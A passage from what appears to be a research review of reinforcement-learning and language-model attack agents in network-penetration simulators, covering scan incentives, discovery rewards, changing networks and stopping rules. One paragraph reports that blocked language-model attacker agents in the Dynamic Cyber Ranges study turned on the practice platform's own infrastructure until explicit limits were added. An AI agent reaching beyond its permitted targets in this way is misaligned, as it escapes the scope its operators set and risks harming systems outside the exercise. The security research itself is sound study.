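The other scenario comes from a 2005 study of network security as a game. The attacker has to steal data from a workstation on a two-machine network, which takes at least five actions and earns 999 points. Actions can fail at random, and the attacker's only feedback is whether each one succeeded, so it learns about the network by attacking it.

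The attackers faced no defender, a defender that acted at random, or, in the two-machine scenario only, a defender that followed a policy computed from its own POMDP. One baseline was the static planner, equivalent to D-PenTesting with d set to 0. The other, used only in the two-machine scenario, was an "oracle" attacker that had planned against the POMDP defender's policy and learned the defender's next move at every step. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 simulated attacks of up to 100 steps.

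With no defender, the two decay models won about as often as the static planner. LD-PenTesting's discounted reward was slightly lower, mostly in the two-machine scenario, because it repeated actions while unsure whether anything was changing. The decay models did significantly better than the static planner against both active defenders. They won every attack against the POMDP defender, although the oracle earned a higher reward. The oracle earned a lower reward than the decay models against the random defender because it had planned for the wrong opponent.

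D-PenTesting had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tried values of d from 0 to 0.95 and used the best one for each defender. But LD-PenTesting, which had no such tuning, did about as well against the active defenders.

In the single-machine scenario, the best d against the random defender was 0.05, which makes sense given the defender's actions. The model's 3,072 states fit three operating systems and eight ports, which would give the defender 20 actions: opening or closing each port, setting each operating system, and doing nothing. Only one of these changes a given port from its current state, so each port would change with a probability of 0.05 per step. The match may be partly luck, because performance was nearly flat for values of d up to about 0.45.

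Above that, performance fell. Schwartz and colleagues observed "many repeated actions" when d was 0.5 or higher. From 0.7 upwards in the single-machine scenario, some attackers repeated the same few actions and never took over a machine that was vulnerable only to a different one. The researchers attribute this to excessive caution, but the decay rule probably contributes too. For a property with two values, d = 0.5 erases all the attacker's information in one step, and a higher d makes its estimate favor the property having flipped. The attacker then almost immediately rates an exploit that has just failed as likely to work, even on a machine that never changes.

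The planners' discount factor of 0.95 also favored acting quickly, because delaying a 9,000-point success by one step lowers its value by as much as 450 points. With the delay included, a port scan lowers the discounted reward by up to 460 points, of which only 10 are its listed penalty, and an operating-system scan by up to 500, of which only 50 are. A scan therefore has to save at least about one later step to be worthwhile, whether or not the information is stale.

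The paper measures success by win rate and discounted reward and doesn't report how many scans any attacker ran. Its discussion of repeated actions doesn't distinguish scans from exploits, and in the two-machine scenario the repeats must mostly be attacks. The results are therefore good evidence that an attacker benefits from expecting change, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from scanning again, even though that follows from the model.

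### Attackers in changing networks since 2020

*SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in security, found that 30 of 66 papers ignored or inadequately handled changes that were part of their task. Some studies change the network only between versions of the task. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), for example, reassigns the addresses in an otherwise fixed network. An agent may have to scan again in each version, but its scan results don't go stale while it is using them.

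*DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator, built on the earlier NASimEmu, in which the network changes during the attack. Services can disappear and return, actions can time out, and an intrusion-detection system responds to suspicious activity. Scans also return wrong results between 1.5% and 7% of the time, depending on the type of scan. These errors are a reason to repeat a scan even if nothing has changed. If a service is equally likely to be present or absent, one scan with a 7% error rate gives 93% confidence, and a second, independent scan with the same result raises this to 99.4%.

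Hassan and colleagues compared agents that faced all these difficulties from the start of training with agents that met them in stages. On a reference network of about 83 hosts, three simpler designs captured one or two sensitive hosts on average without staged training and 27 to 30 with it. The researchers' own design, which sets intermediate goals, captured about 30 either way, but it used all 400 available steps without staged training and only 113 with it.

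The study doesn't report scan counts, but these figures show that the staged agent had too few steps to scan each of the network's 12 subnets once and each host twice. Those scans would take 178 steps. Each capture takes at least one action, which leaves at most about 83 steps for everything else. The agent therefore couldn't have kept a map of the whole network up to date with scans that thorough. Because the experiments switched on all four difficulties together, we can't tell how changing services alone affected its scanning.

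*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year in which new weaknesses appear on the dates they became public and a defender patches old ones. The attacker earns a small reward for each successful scan, so it has a reason to scan besides gaining information. Without a defender, the attacker always reached its goal. On one of the two test networks, a well-resourced defender cut the success rate of a data-theft campaign to 3% by patching the most important machines first, compared with 83% when patching by severity score.

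Della Penna and colleagues trained the attacker without a defender, so it had no chance to learn that a weakness it found might later be patched. Some of its failures may come from relying on old scans. The study doesn't separate these failures from cases in which patching left no way in. Its maps of the attacker's activity also combine scans with other actions.

Training with a defender affects agents differently. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) tested a learning attacker against two kinds of defence. Patching the routes it used most made its predictions of future reward much less accurate but hardly reduced the reward it earned. Randomly re-hardening the system moderately reduced its reward and kept its learning unstable.

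*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model attacker on realistic practice networks with and without a defending agent. In one scenario, the defender changed passwords during the exercise, and the attacker needed about 12 hours instead of 4 and compromised 6 hosts instead of 11. In another, it compromised none, compared with 16 when there was no defender. These are single runs, and the defender had a 30-minute head start, so part of the effect comes from blocking the attacker before it had learned anything that could go stale.

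During development, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also saw blocked attackers turn to the practice platform's own infrastructure, and had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions. A defender that closes known routes gives an attacker a reason to look for new ones, including on machines it would otherwise have ignored. Simple decay would not produce this behaviour, since it only makes old targets worth rechecking.

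## Paying for each host found in NASim and NASimJax

The planners of Sarraute, Schwartz and their colleagues start with a list of the machines on the network, and every scan lowers their immediate reward. In NASim and its descendants, an agent must discover a machine before attacking it, and often earns a small reward for the discovery.

Schwartz and Kurniawati released NASim in 2019. According to the front page of its manual, *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator's documentation!*, NASim is meant to capture the main features of penetration testing without copying every detail of a real attack. Simon and colleagues built NASimJax on the same design, but it runs on graphics processors. It trains agents up to 80 times faster, at about 4 million simulated steps per second, and can generate a new random network for every attack.

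### Four scans and the access they need

Both simulators distinguish two levels of access to a host. User access is limited, and root access gives full control. An exploit usually gives user access, and a second kind of action, privilege escalation, raises it to root. NASim's *Actions* lists four scans, which differ in where the agent needs access:

| Scan | What it reveals | Where the agent needs access |
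|---|---|---|
| Operating-system scan | The target's operating system | A compromised host that can reach the target |
| Service scan | Programs on the target that accept network connections | A compromised host that can reach the target |
| Process scan | Other programs running on the target | The target itself |
| Subnet scan | Hosts in the target's subnet and in connected subnets | The target itself |

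By default, NASim requires user access for both the process scan and the subnet scan. In StochNASim, Simon and colleagues kept this for the process scan but required root access for the subnet scan. In an early version of the NASimJax paper, they specify only "sufficient privileges", which could mean user or root access.

Under these rules, the agent cannot map the whole network before attacking, as Core Security's product did. The agent has to break into a machine and scan from there to see further into the network, so taking over a host with no value of its own can serve as reconnaissance.

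NASimJax gives the agent another reason to break into worthless hosts. Scans don't reveal whether a host is sensitive; only a successful exploit or escalation does. Because the number of sensitive hosts varies, the agent also can't tell how many are left to find.

### What the discovery reward buys

NASimJax uses the same reward rule as StochNASim: when a subnet scan discovers n new hosts, the agent earns V_d points for each, minus the cost of the scan. NASimJax sets both V_d and the cost to 1, so the agent earns n − 1 points. Each host counts only once, so the agent loses a point if it repeats a scan that has already revealed every host it can find.

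If the agent already has the access it needs on a host, scanning from it breaks even at one new host. If the agent has to take over the host first, the exploit and the escalation each deduct 3 points. The scan deducts 1 more, so the agent must find seven new hosts to break even on discovery alone. If user access is enough, the agent can skip the escalation and break even at four.

StochNASim also gives 5 points for gaining root access to an ordinary host, which lowers the break-even point from seven new hosts to two if V_d is 1. (The paper's list of settings omits V_d, but 1 is the default in NASim's network generator, which StochNASim relies on.) Exploits and escalations each succeed 90% of the time, so the agent needs about 1.11 attempts at each on average. The two steps together then cost about 6.67 points, which raises the break-even point to 2.67 hosts, or three in practice.

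| Starting point | Points to recover through discovery | New hosts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent already has the access it needs | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit needed, user access is enough | 4 | 4 |
| Exploit and escalation needed | 7 | 7 |
| The same, with 5 points for the host | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with 5 points and 90% success | 2.67 | 3 |

These figures assume that the agent knows which exploit and escalation will work. In StochNASim it may first need to scan for the operating system, services and processes, which deducts 3 more points. The last row then becomes 5.67 points, or six new hosts. StochNASim's largest networks have only eight hosts, so the discovery reward will rarely make up for the points lost by breaking into an unfamiliar machine.

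Seven new hosts is also a lot for one scan in NASimJax. Its networks have 16, 26 or 40 hosts in 7, 10 or 16 subnets respectively, which is between two and three hosts per subnet. The topology density setting is the probability that two subnets are connected. At the middle densities, which Simon and colleagues used for their main baselines, a subnet has about one connected neighbour on average, so a scan reveals two or three new hosts at most. At the highest densities, a scan reveals an average of about three new hosts in the smallest networks and five or six in the largest.

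The reward is therefore usually large enough to make an agent scan from hosts it has already taken over, but too small on its own to justify taking over more. It may justify taking over a well-connected host, especially early in the attack, when most of that host's neighbours are still undiscovered.

Discounting makes the reward for finding hosts a little less attractive. The main learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.995, so each extra step lowers the value of all later rewards by about 0.5%. A one-step delay lowers the value of a 50-point target by about 0.25 points. If the agent expects another 300 points, the delay lowers their value by 1.5 points, and even a scan from a host it already controls must find three new hosts to be worthwhile.

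### The last target

The way an attack ends gives the agent another reason to scan. According to NASim's *Environment*, an attack ends when the agent has taken over every sensitive host or reached the step limit, if there is one. The agent has no stopping action. Capturing the last sensitive host therefore ends its chance to earn more discovery rewards.

Suppose an agent is about to take over the last target, worth 50 points, and also has root access to a host next to a subnet with three undiscovered, worthless machines. Scanning that subnet first earns 3 points, minus 1 for the scan itself, and delays the final reward by one step. The net gain is about 1.75 points, so the best plan is to scan the subnet and then take the target. If V_d were zero, the same scan would lose 1.25 points and the agent should skip it.

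An agent's observations in NASimJax usually don't establish that only one target is left. But the agent faces a similar choice whenever they suggest that its next capture might be the last.

How much the discovery reward matters depends on its size relative to the main reward. In NASimJax's 40-host networks, an average of six hosts are sensitive, worth 300 points in total, while discovering every host would earn at most 40. By contrast, the defaults in NASim's *Scenario Generator* subtract 1 for every action and give 1 for each newly discovered host, but only 10 for each of the two targets. In a 40-host network with these defaults, an agent could earn more from discovering every host than from the targets.

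Under those defaults, the agent also loses far fewer points when it takes over hosts for discovery. If an exploit gives user access, the exploit and the scan together deduct 2 points, so the agent breaks even by finding two new hosts. If the exploit gives root access immediately, the agent also earns 1 point for an ordinary host, so it breaks even by finding one new host.

Not every NASim network has a discovery reward. NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios*, a guide to writing networks by hand, lists settings for scan costs, host values and the step limit, but none for a discovery reward. It also allows negative host values, for example to penalise an agent for breaking into a decoy. This lets a designer discourage attacks on certain off-path hosts, although the penalty would not apply to scanning them.

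### Hosts that the agent must discover first

The discovery requirement makes some subnet scans necessary even without a discovery reward. NASim and NASimJax implement it differently.

NASim includes every host's address in the agent's list of actions because, according to its manual, typical neural networks need a fixed number of possible actions. The agent therefore knows how many hosts there are before it scans anything. It still needs subnet scans, because an exploit can succeed only if its target is both discovered and reachable.

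Like NASim, NASimJax has a fixed list of actions, but it blocks those aimed at undiscovered or unreachable hosts. In NASim, an agent without this filter can lose points by attacking a host too early, and has to learn from these failures to scan first. An agent in NASimJax may scan before attacking only because the simulator allows nothing else, so this behavior doesn't show that the agent has learned the value of scanning.

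Suppose the only route to a target leads from the DMZ through subnet A to subnet B. The agent has to take over a host in the DMZ and scan from it to discover A, then do the same in A to discover B. It needs both scans no matter how much it has already learned about the network.

The requirement justifies only these two subnet scans. But each scan reveals all hosts in the connected subnets, whether or not the agent needs them. If A is connected to B and four other subnets, a single scan reveals the hosts in all five. The number of discovered hosts is therefore a poor measure of off-path probing. A better measure would count the scans and exploits aimed at individual hosts outside the target path, plus the subnet scans the agent could have skipped.

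### Why an exploit costs three times as much as a scan

Simon and colleagues chose the 3:1 cost ratio in NASimJax to discourage brute-force strategies that skip information gathering. They describe the discovery reward as "a mild incentive for exploration", and it is far smaller than the reward for a sensitive host.

The discovery reward strengthens the incentive to look for more hosts, while the higher cost ratio strengthens the incentive to scan individual hosts before attacking them. If exactly one of several equally likely exploits works, the 3:1 ratio makes it worth scanning for the right one with only two candidates. With equal costs, as in NASim's generator, scanning is worthwhile only with at least four candidates.

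NASimJax's hosts can have several weaknesses, however, which makes scanning less useful. There are three possible vulnerable services, and the density setting is 0.7. Suppose each service is present with a probability of 0.7 and the agent already knows the operating system. If it tries the exploits in turn, it expects 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 0.417 failures due to missing services. Each failure deducts 3 points, so a service scan would save about 1.25 points. The scan itself deducts 1 point, leaving a net gain of about 0.25. If a failed exploit also deducted 1 point, scanning would lose more than half a point.

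Another rule may remove even this small gain. NASimJax also speeds up training by blocking exploits and escalations that don't match a host's combination of operating system and software. If it uses the host's true configuration to decide which ones to block, every exploit still available fits the host, and the agent could choose any of them without scanning.

Under such a rule, an agent that skips service scans might be acting sensibly in the simulator, even though a human tester who did the same would be careless. The subnet scan would still be useful because it finds and unlocks hosts. The simulator would therefore reward finding more machines but give the agent little reason to examine each one closely.

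### Results in networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts

Simon and colleagues measured the solve rate, the share of networks in which the agent captured every sensitive host within the step limit. They compared PPO, a learning algorithm that adjusts the agent's policy directly, with PQN, which estimates the value of each action. Agents trained for 100 million steps on networks of 16 hosts, 500 million on networks of 26 and 1 billion on networks of 40. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and evaluated the agents on 50 networks.

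The algorithms did about equally well on the two smaller network sizes. With 40 hosts, PQN solved about 37% of the networks and PPO about 15%. Simon and colleagues did not consider either result good enough to count as a meaningful policy.

The researchers also varied topology density to test whether agents could handle networks unlike those they had trained on. With 16 hosts, the training density made little difference. With 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on the sparsest networks did best, even when the test networks were denser. The researchers attribute this to many sparse networks having few reachable hosts, which lets agents learn on short attacks before facing longer ones.

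The method of choosing training networks mattered most at high densities. In the densest 26-host setting, agents trained on a new random network for each attack solved only about 29% of the test networks, and a version with a built-in memory solved about 19%. With the same memory, agents trained by any of three methods that return to networks where the agent still has much to learn solved more than 90%. With 40 hosts, the corresponding results ranged from about 31% to 72%.

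Density affects the incentive to scan as well as the length of the attack. In a 40-host network at the lowest density, an average subnet scan could reveal about one new host, so the discovery reward barely covers the scan's cost. At the highest density, it could reveal five or six. The agents that did best had therefore trained on the networks where scanning was least rewarding. This suggests that learning to attack dense networks doesn't require a generous discovery reward, but the difference in difficulty could explain the result just as well.

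None of these results shows how much the agents scanned. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the solve rate does not measure action efficiency, stealth or the quality of the attack path. An agent could run operating-system and service scans on all 40 hosts well within the 500-step limit, lose 80 points and still count as fully successful. The simulator also leaves out detection and defenders, so nobody responds to noisy scanning.

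The researchers used a V_d of 1 in every configuration, so we can't compare their agents with agents that earned nothing for discovering hosts. Such a comparison would need to include scan counts, since removing the reward might change what the agents do without changing how often they succeed.

### Learning, brute-force and random attackers

A study from Sandia National Laboratories does report individual actions, although its rewards are very different. In *Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning*, Fragkos and Jones used NASim to model a small solar power plant's network, which has one machine in the DMZ, one controller and three sensitive machines in a third subnet. A successful service or process scan earns 50 points and a privilege escalation earns 100, while each scan deducts only 1 point.

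The study, published in 2026, compared two learning algorithms, DQN and Deep SARSA, with an attacker that tries every action in order and another that acts at random. The learning agents trained separately for three objectives. They trained both with the whole network visible and with the network hidden at the start.

| Objective | Learning agents | Brute force | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a subnet scan | 2 actions | 52 | 12 |
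| Run service and process scans on the three sensitive machines | 22–28 actions | Over 200 | Over 200 |
| Gain root access to the three machines | About 25 actions or fewer | About 188 | Over 400 |

The simpler attackers needed more than 200 actions in only three of their six results, although the abstract suggests they always did. The learning agents were still clearly faster on every objective.

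Under the first objective, the learning agents scanned their own subnet and did not try to reach any other. We would expect this of agents whose task ends there, and being able to scan did not lead them to go further.

For the second objective, which was only to scan, Fragkos and Jones report that the agents made between 6 and 11 exploit attempts, and describe these as mistaken or unnecessary. Under NASim's usual access rules, however, many were necessary. The agent has to break into the DMZ machine and the controller to reach the sensitive subnet, and then into each of the three machines to run a process scan. That requires five successful exploits, or about six attempts on average at the study's success rates of 80% and 90%. Deep SARSA made exactly six when it could see the network.

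The agents seem to have wasted more actions on scanning. Subtracting exploits and escalations from the totals leaves 13 to 16 scans in each run, about twice as many as necessary. The task needs six service and process scans, plus one or two subnet scans to discover the machines. An extra scan lowered the reward by only 1 point, while a useful one earned 50, so the agents had little incentive to learn to avoid extra scans.

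Hiding the network made little difference. DQN needed 28 actions instead of 25 for the second objective, and Deep SARSA needed 23 instead of 22. But Fragkos and Jones tested the agents on the same network they had trained on, so the agents could learn its layout during training. By the test, a scan gave them little new information, even if the simulator hid the network at the start. Their remaining reasons to scan were the rewards and the rules about discovery. The comparison therefore shows that learning agents can memorise an efficient attack, but it provides little evidence about how they would explore an unfamiliar network.

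### Dense and sparse rewards for defending agents

The discovery reward is a dense reward, which gives an agent frequent feedback before it reaches its goal. A sparse reward gives feedback only in a few situations, such as success or complete failure. Dense rewards can speed up learning, but an agent may start pursuing them for their own sake.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested this trade-off in agents that defend networks, so their results are only indirect evidence about attackers. They used chains of 2 to 50 machines in the Yawning Titan simulator and a 13-host company network in the MiniCAGE simulator. For each setting, they trained 25 agents and evaluated each final policy over 1,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps.

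They compared five reward functions. The sparse positive reward gives a point for each step on which no machine is compromised, and in MiniCAGE it also requires that the attacker is still in the user subnet. The sparse negative reward subtracts a point only in the worst situation, which is when every machine is compromised in Yawning Titan, or when the attacker disrupts the main server in MiniCAGE. The third function combines these two. The other two are dense. One subtracts a point for every compromised machine on every step. The other, the complex dense function, also penalises the defender's own actions in Yawning Titan, and is the simulator's standard reward in MiniCAGE.

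To compare the agents fairly, Bates and colleagues counted the largest number of compromised machines during each step, including any that the defender restored before the step ended. Lower numbers are better. These are the results for PPO, with Yawning Titan's larger set of defensive actions:

| Reward function | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
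| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense | 6.29 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two functions with a sparse positive reward did much better than the dense ones. In the 50-machine network, when the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents trained with either function found an optimal policy, while none of the agents trained with dense rewards did.

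The advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE. The complex dense reward also did better in the worst 5% of cases and led to fewer disruptions of the main server (0.03 per attack, compared with 0.28 for the sparse positive reward). The case for sparse rewards in this more realistic simulator is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

Defenders in Yawning Titan could scan the network without penalty, yet most groups averaged fewer than two scans in 100 steps. The exception was the sparse negative group, which averaged about 12 when the defender moved first. The agents' observations already included which machines were compromised, so scanning probably added little information.

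Bates and colleagues point out that sparse rewards work well for defenders partly because each attack begins with the network in or near the desired state. A defender can earn the reward from the first step and learn to keep it. An attacker starts far from its goal and may need a long series of successful actions before it earns a reward. In a large network, an untrained attacker might never reach a sensitive host, so it would learn nothing from a sparse reward. A discovery reward lets it start learning before it reaches one.

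Discovery rewards can provide this help without permanently rewarding the agent for finding more hosts. Bates and colleagues cite an established result that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they equal the difference in "potential" between successive states. For discovery, the potential could be V_d times the number of hosts discovered so far. Ignoring discounting, a scan that finds n new hosts raises this potential by V_d × n, which is the reward NASimJax gives.

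But for the best policy to stay the same, the potential must return to zero when the attack ends. The simulator would then have to deduct V_d for every discovered host, so that a complete map and a minimal one yielded the same total. With discounting, it would also need to deduct a small amount at each step. NASimJax lets the agent keep the points, which is why mapping the worthless subnet first is the better plan in the earlier example with one target left. A final deduction would remove the 3 points, leaving only the cost of the scan and the delay.

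## Searching for targets of unknown number and place in NASimEmu

An agent in NASimJax keeps its points for discovering hosts, so it may map a subnet it has no other use for. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), an extension of NASim, removed that incentive. Every step carries a small penalty, and the agent earns a reward only when it gains privileged access to a sensitive host. But it doesn't know how many sensitive hosts exist or where they are, and the attack ends only when the agent chooses a stopping action.

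NASimEmu stands for Network Attack Simulator & Emulator. The emulator runs the same kind of attack on virtual machines with real operating systems, and an agent trained in the simulator can act there without changes. Janisch and colleagues wanted both parts to hide anything a real attacker wouldn't know. They objected to the common practice of training and testing an agent in one fixed network, where it can memorize the route. NASimEmu can generate a new network for each attack, and it shuffles the numbering of hosts and subnets. The agent sees only the hosts it has discovered, so the size of its observation doesn't reveal how many there are in total.

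### Why the attack doesn't end by itself

Janisch and colleagues dropped NASim's automatic ending because a real attacker cannot know that it has just found the last sensitive host.

The automatic ending also helps an agent earlier in the attack. As long as the attack continues, an agent in NASim can infer that at least one target remains, so it never has to consider whether the search is pointless. In NASimJax it can also count on reaching the target, because Simon and colleagues generate only solvable networks. An agent in NASimEmu can assume neither, because some networks have no sensitive hosts and in others it may be unable to reach all of them.

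An earlier change to NASim had made searching easier. According to its change log on PyPI, an index of Python software, NASim began in December 2021 to show a host's value as soon as the agent gained any access to it, so the agent could decide whether root access was worth the effort. The user whose GitHub account hosts NASimEmu proposed the change. NASimEmu's emulator follows the same principle by storing the sensitive data in a file that any user of the machine can see but only a privileged user can read.

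### How many hosts to examine

Here is an illustration of the search problem. Suppose k sensitive hosts lie at random among n hosts, and the agent knows k. It examines hosts one at a time and stops when it has found the last sensitive one. The sensitive hosts divide the n − k worthless ones into k + 1 groups: those before the first sensitive host, those between each pair, and those after the last. Each group has (n − k)/(k + 1) hosts on average, and the agent skips only the final group. The expected number of hosts it examines is therefore

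n − (n − k)/(k + 1) = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

With two targets among eight hosts, the agent examines six hosts on average. Four of those are worthless, but no agent with the same knowledge could do better.

If the simulator automatically ends the search when the last target is found, an agent gets this result even without knowing k. Otherwise, an agent that has found both targets has two unexamined hosts left on average and has to decide whether to continue.

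The decision to keep searching depends on the probability p that the next host is sensitive. Suppose a sensitive host is worth 100 points and examining a host deducts 7: 1 for a scan, 3 for an exploit and 3 for privilege escalation, as in StochNASim. Considered by itself, a host is worth examining as long as 100p is greater than 7, so the search continues until p falls below 7%.

How p changes during the search depends on what the agent knows about the number of targets. If it knows that two of eight hosts are sensitive, each worthless host it finds raises the chance that any remaining host is sensitive, from 25% at the start to 40% after three. If each host is sensitive with a known, independent probability, p stays the same whatever the agent finds, so it should examine either all of the hosts or none. If the agent doesn't know how common sensitive hosts are, each worthless one lowers the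 chance for the rest.

For example, suppose an eight-host network is equally likely to be empty, with no sensitive hosts, or rich, with each host having an independent 30% chance of being sensitive. As the agent finds only worthless hosts, an empty network becomes more likely:

| Worthless hosts found so far | Chance that the next host is sensitive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 12.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% |
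| 3 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4.3% |

Under the 7% rule, the agent gives up after four worthless hosts. But this is slightly too early. If the fifth host turned out to be sensitive, the agent would know that the network was rich, and each of the three remaining hosts would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 7 = 23 points on average. Examining the fifth host therefore has an expected value of

0.058 × (100 + 3 × 23) − 7 ≈ 2.8

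After five worthless hosts, the same calculation gives about −0.7, so the agent should stop. It will have lost 35 points if the network is empty. In about 11% of rich networks, it will stop with at least one target still among the last three hosts.

The 7% rule is based only on the next step. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a text on optimal stopping, explains when such a rule is optimal. In a monotone problem, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, no later result can reverse it. The eight-host example isn't monotone, because finding a single sensitive host would make further search worthwhile again.

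The same issue arises in a proofreading problem that Hardwick helped to analyse. A manuscript has an unknown number of misprints, and each reading and each misprint left at the end has a cost. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the best plan fixes the number of readings in advance, because the number of misprints already found is independent of the number that remain. If it follows a binomial distribution, looking one step ahead is optimal in many important cases. In *A Poisson Fishing Model*, Ferguson (1994) links this problem to fishing, foraging, auditing and software debugging, and observes that researchers in these fields often recompute results without knowing of one another's work.

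### Clues that narrow the search

In NASimEmu's experiments, every sensitive host runs a particular database service, and some worthless hosts run it too. A service scan that doesn't find the database therefore rules the host out. If the scan does find it, the host is more likely to be sensitive, but the agent has to break in to be sure.

Such a clue lowers the probability at which a host is worth examining. Using the same penalties as before, suppose that 30% of worthless hosts run the database. The agent scans every host it considers, attacks only those with the database, and escalates only if it then sees that the host is sensitive. Its expected deduction is

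1 + 3 × [p + 0.3(1 − p)] + 3p = 1.9 + 5.1p

This is less than 100p once p is above about 2%.

| How the agent learns that a host is worthless | Chance of being sensitive above which the host is worth examining |
|---|---|
| Only after privileged access | 7% |
| After any access | 4.1% |
| Sometimes from a scan, otherwise after any access | 2.0% |

A good clue can therefore make an agent scan more hosts but attack fewer. The agent has reason to check hosts it would otherwise have ignored, because most of those checks will need only a scan.

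Scanning one host can also tell the agent about other hosts in its subnet. Suppose the agent has found a service subnet, in which half the hosts are sensitive, and a user subnet, in which none are, but doesn't know which is which. It scans a host in one of them and finds no database. This happens with 35% of hosts in the service subnet and 70% of those in the user subnet, so the chance that the scanned host is in the service subnet falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

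Another host in the same subnet now has a 1/6 chance of being sensitive, compared with 1/3 for a host in the other subnet, so the agent should switch subnets.

This inference can rely only on the type of subnet, because NASimEmu chooses each host's configuration independently in networks like those used in the experiments. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

### Four types of network

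Janisch and colleagues designed four types of network for their experiments. The connections between subnets are fixed within each type, but the number of hosts and their configurations vary.

| Type | Subnets | Where the targets can be |
|---|---|---|
| One subnet | User subnet behind the DMZ | Nowhere |
| Two subnets | User and service subnets behind the DMZ | Service subnet |
| Three subnets, entry through the DMZ | As above, with a database subnet behind the user subnet | Service and database subnets |
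| Three subnets, entry through the user subnet | As above | As above |

In the first type of network, the agent does best to stop as soon as it recognises the type. An agent that knew all four types could scan the DMZ server, take it over and run a subnet scan from there. If the scan revealed only one further subnet, the agent could conclude that there was nothing to find and stop after three actions. A real attacker has no list of four possible networks, so finding only one further subnet wouldn't prove that there was nothing to find.

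To tell the second type from the third, the agent has to take over a user machine and scan from it. The machine has no value of its own, but the scan either reveals the database subnet or shows that there isn't one. Scanning again from another machine in the same user subnet would reveal nothing new, because NASimEmu's firewall either blocks or allows all traffic between two subnets.

The baseline agents could do neither of these things properly. According to Janisch and colleagues, the agents' neural networks produce a probability for each action on each host. Stopping isn't aimed at any host, so it isn't one of these actions. The agents also had no memory beyond the current observation, which doesn't change when a subnet scan finds nothing new, so after such a scan they could not tell that they had already looked.

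Janisch and colleagues knew this when they included the network without targets. They wanted to make learning harder and leave a challenge for later agents.

### Testing agents in unfamiliar networks

The main experiment compared two agents, both trained with PPO, the algorithm that Simon and colleagues later used in NASimJax. The first used a standard neural network with room for 30 hosts and separate weights for each position in its host list, so what it learned about the third host didn't automatically apply to the fourth. The second, the invariant agent, processed every host with the same weights and could handle any number of them. It combined the results into a summary of the whole network and also received the order in which it had discovered the hosts. It had 4,684 parameters, compared with 77,294 for the standard agent.

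Both agents trained on the one-subnet and two-subnet types and were tested on the two three-subnet types. In one version of the experiment, they trained on small networks and were tested on medium ones. The other version reversed the sizes because small networks never filled the standard agent's 30 places, which put it at a disadvantage. Apart from single-host subnets, the small networks had subnets of 1 to 3 and 2 to 5 hosts, and the medium ones had subnets of 4 to 6 and 6 to 10.

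In the training networks, the two agents earned about the same average reward per step. In the unfamiliar networks, the invariant agent earned more in both versions, averaged over six training runs. Janisch and colleagues call this initial evidence. The two designs differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show which feature helped. The test networks also differed from the training networks in both size and layout. Reward per step doesn't measure how many hosts an agent scanned before it found a target.

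Making an agent independent of particular addresses can limit how it searches. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* includes an agent that replaces addresses with general descriptions, such as an internal network with a certain number of known hosts. If several hosts fit the description it has chosen, it typically picks one at random. Such an agent can cope with new addresses but can't direct its search among hosts that share a description.

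Janisch and colleagues ended every attack after 20 steps because the agents couldn't stop by themselves. The goal was therefore to take over as many sensitive hosts as possible in that time.

Entering through the DMZ and finding the next subnets takes at least three steps if the agent scans the server first. Each sensitive host usually takes three more: a scan, an exploit and an escalation. The agent therefore has time for about five sensitive hosts, even if it never examines a worthless one. In a medium network, it will normally reach the step limit before it has examined every host, so the order in which it examines them matters. In a small network without targets, it may examine everything and still have to keep acting until the step limit.

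A time limit can also distort what an agent learns. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that if the limit is part of the task, the agent's input should include the time remaining. Neither of NASimEmu's baseline agents appears to have had this input. In one published run, the invariant agent's estimate of its future reward stayed at 6.47 from step 4 to step 9 because its observation hadn't changed. Under a 20-step limit, the estimate should have fallen as time ran out. An agent that doesn't know how much time remains can't learn not to start on a new host when it has too few steps left to finish.

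### One run on virtual machines

Janisch and colleagues also deployed an invariant agent in the emulator, after training it on small networks of the first two types. The emulated network had eight machines to attack. Their log covers 18 actions, numbered 0 to 17, and includes the agent's estimate of future reward before each one. These estimates are evidently not on the same scale as the 100-point value of a sensitive host, so changes in them are more informative than their levels.

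| Steps | What the agent did | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Scanned and took over the DMZ server, then found four hosts in two subnets | 11.46 |
| 3 | Scanned a host in one subnet and found no database service | 6.47 |
| 4–9 | Ran three process scans and took over the host on the third attempt; it held nothing of value | 6.28 |
| 10–13 | Ran two more process scans on that host and two on its neighbour | 6.28 |
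| 14 | Scanned a host in the other subnet and found the database service | 12.98 |
| 15–16 | Took over this host on the second attempt and saw that it was sensitive | 16.02 |
| 17 | Gained privileged access and recovered the data | Not listed |

Janisch and colleagues explain the move to the other subnet much as they do in the example with two subnets. They suggest that the agent could tell from its training that the first subnet was probably the user subnet and therefore had no sensitive hosts.

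This may be right, but one run is weak evidence for it. Two of the three remaining unscanned hosts were in the other subnet, so an agent choosing among them at random would have gone there two times out of three. The agent also ran two process scans on the worthless host's neighbour before moving.

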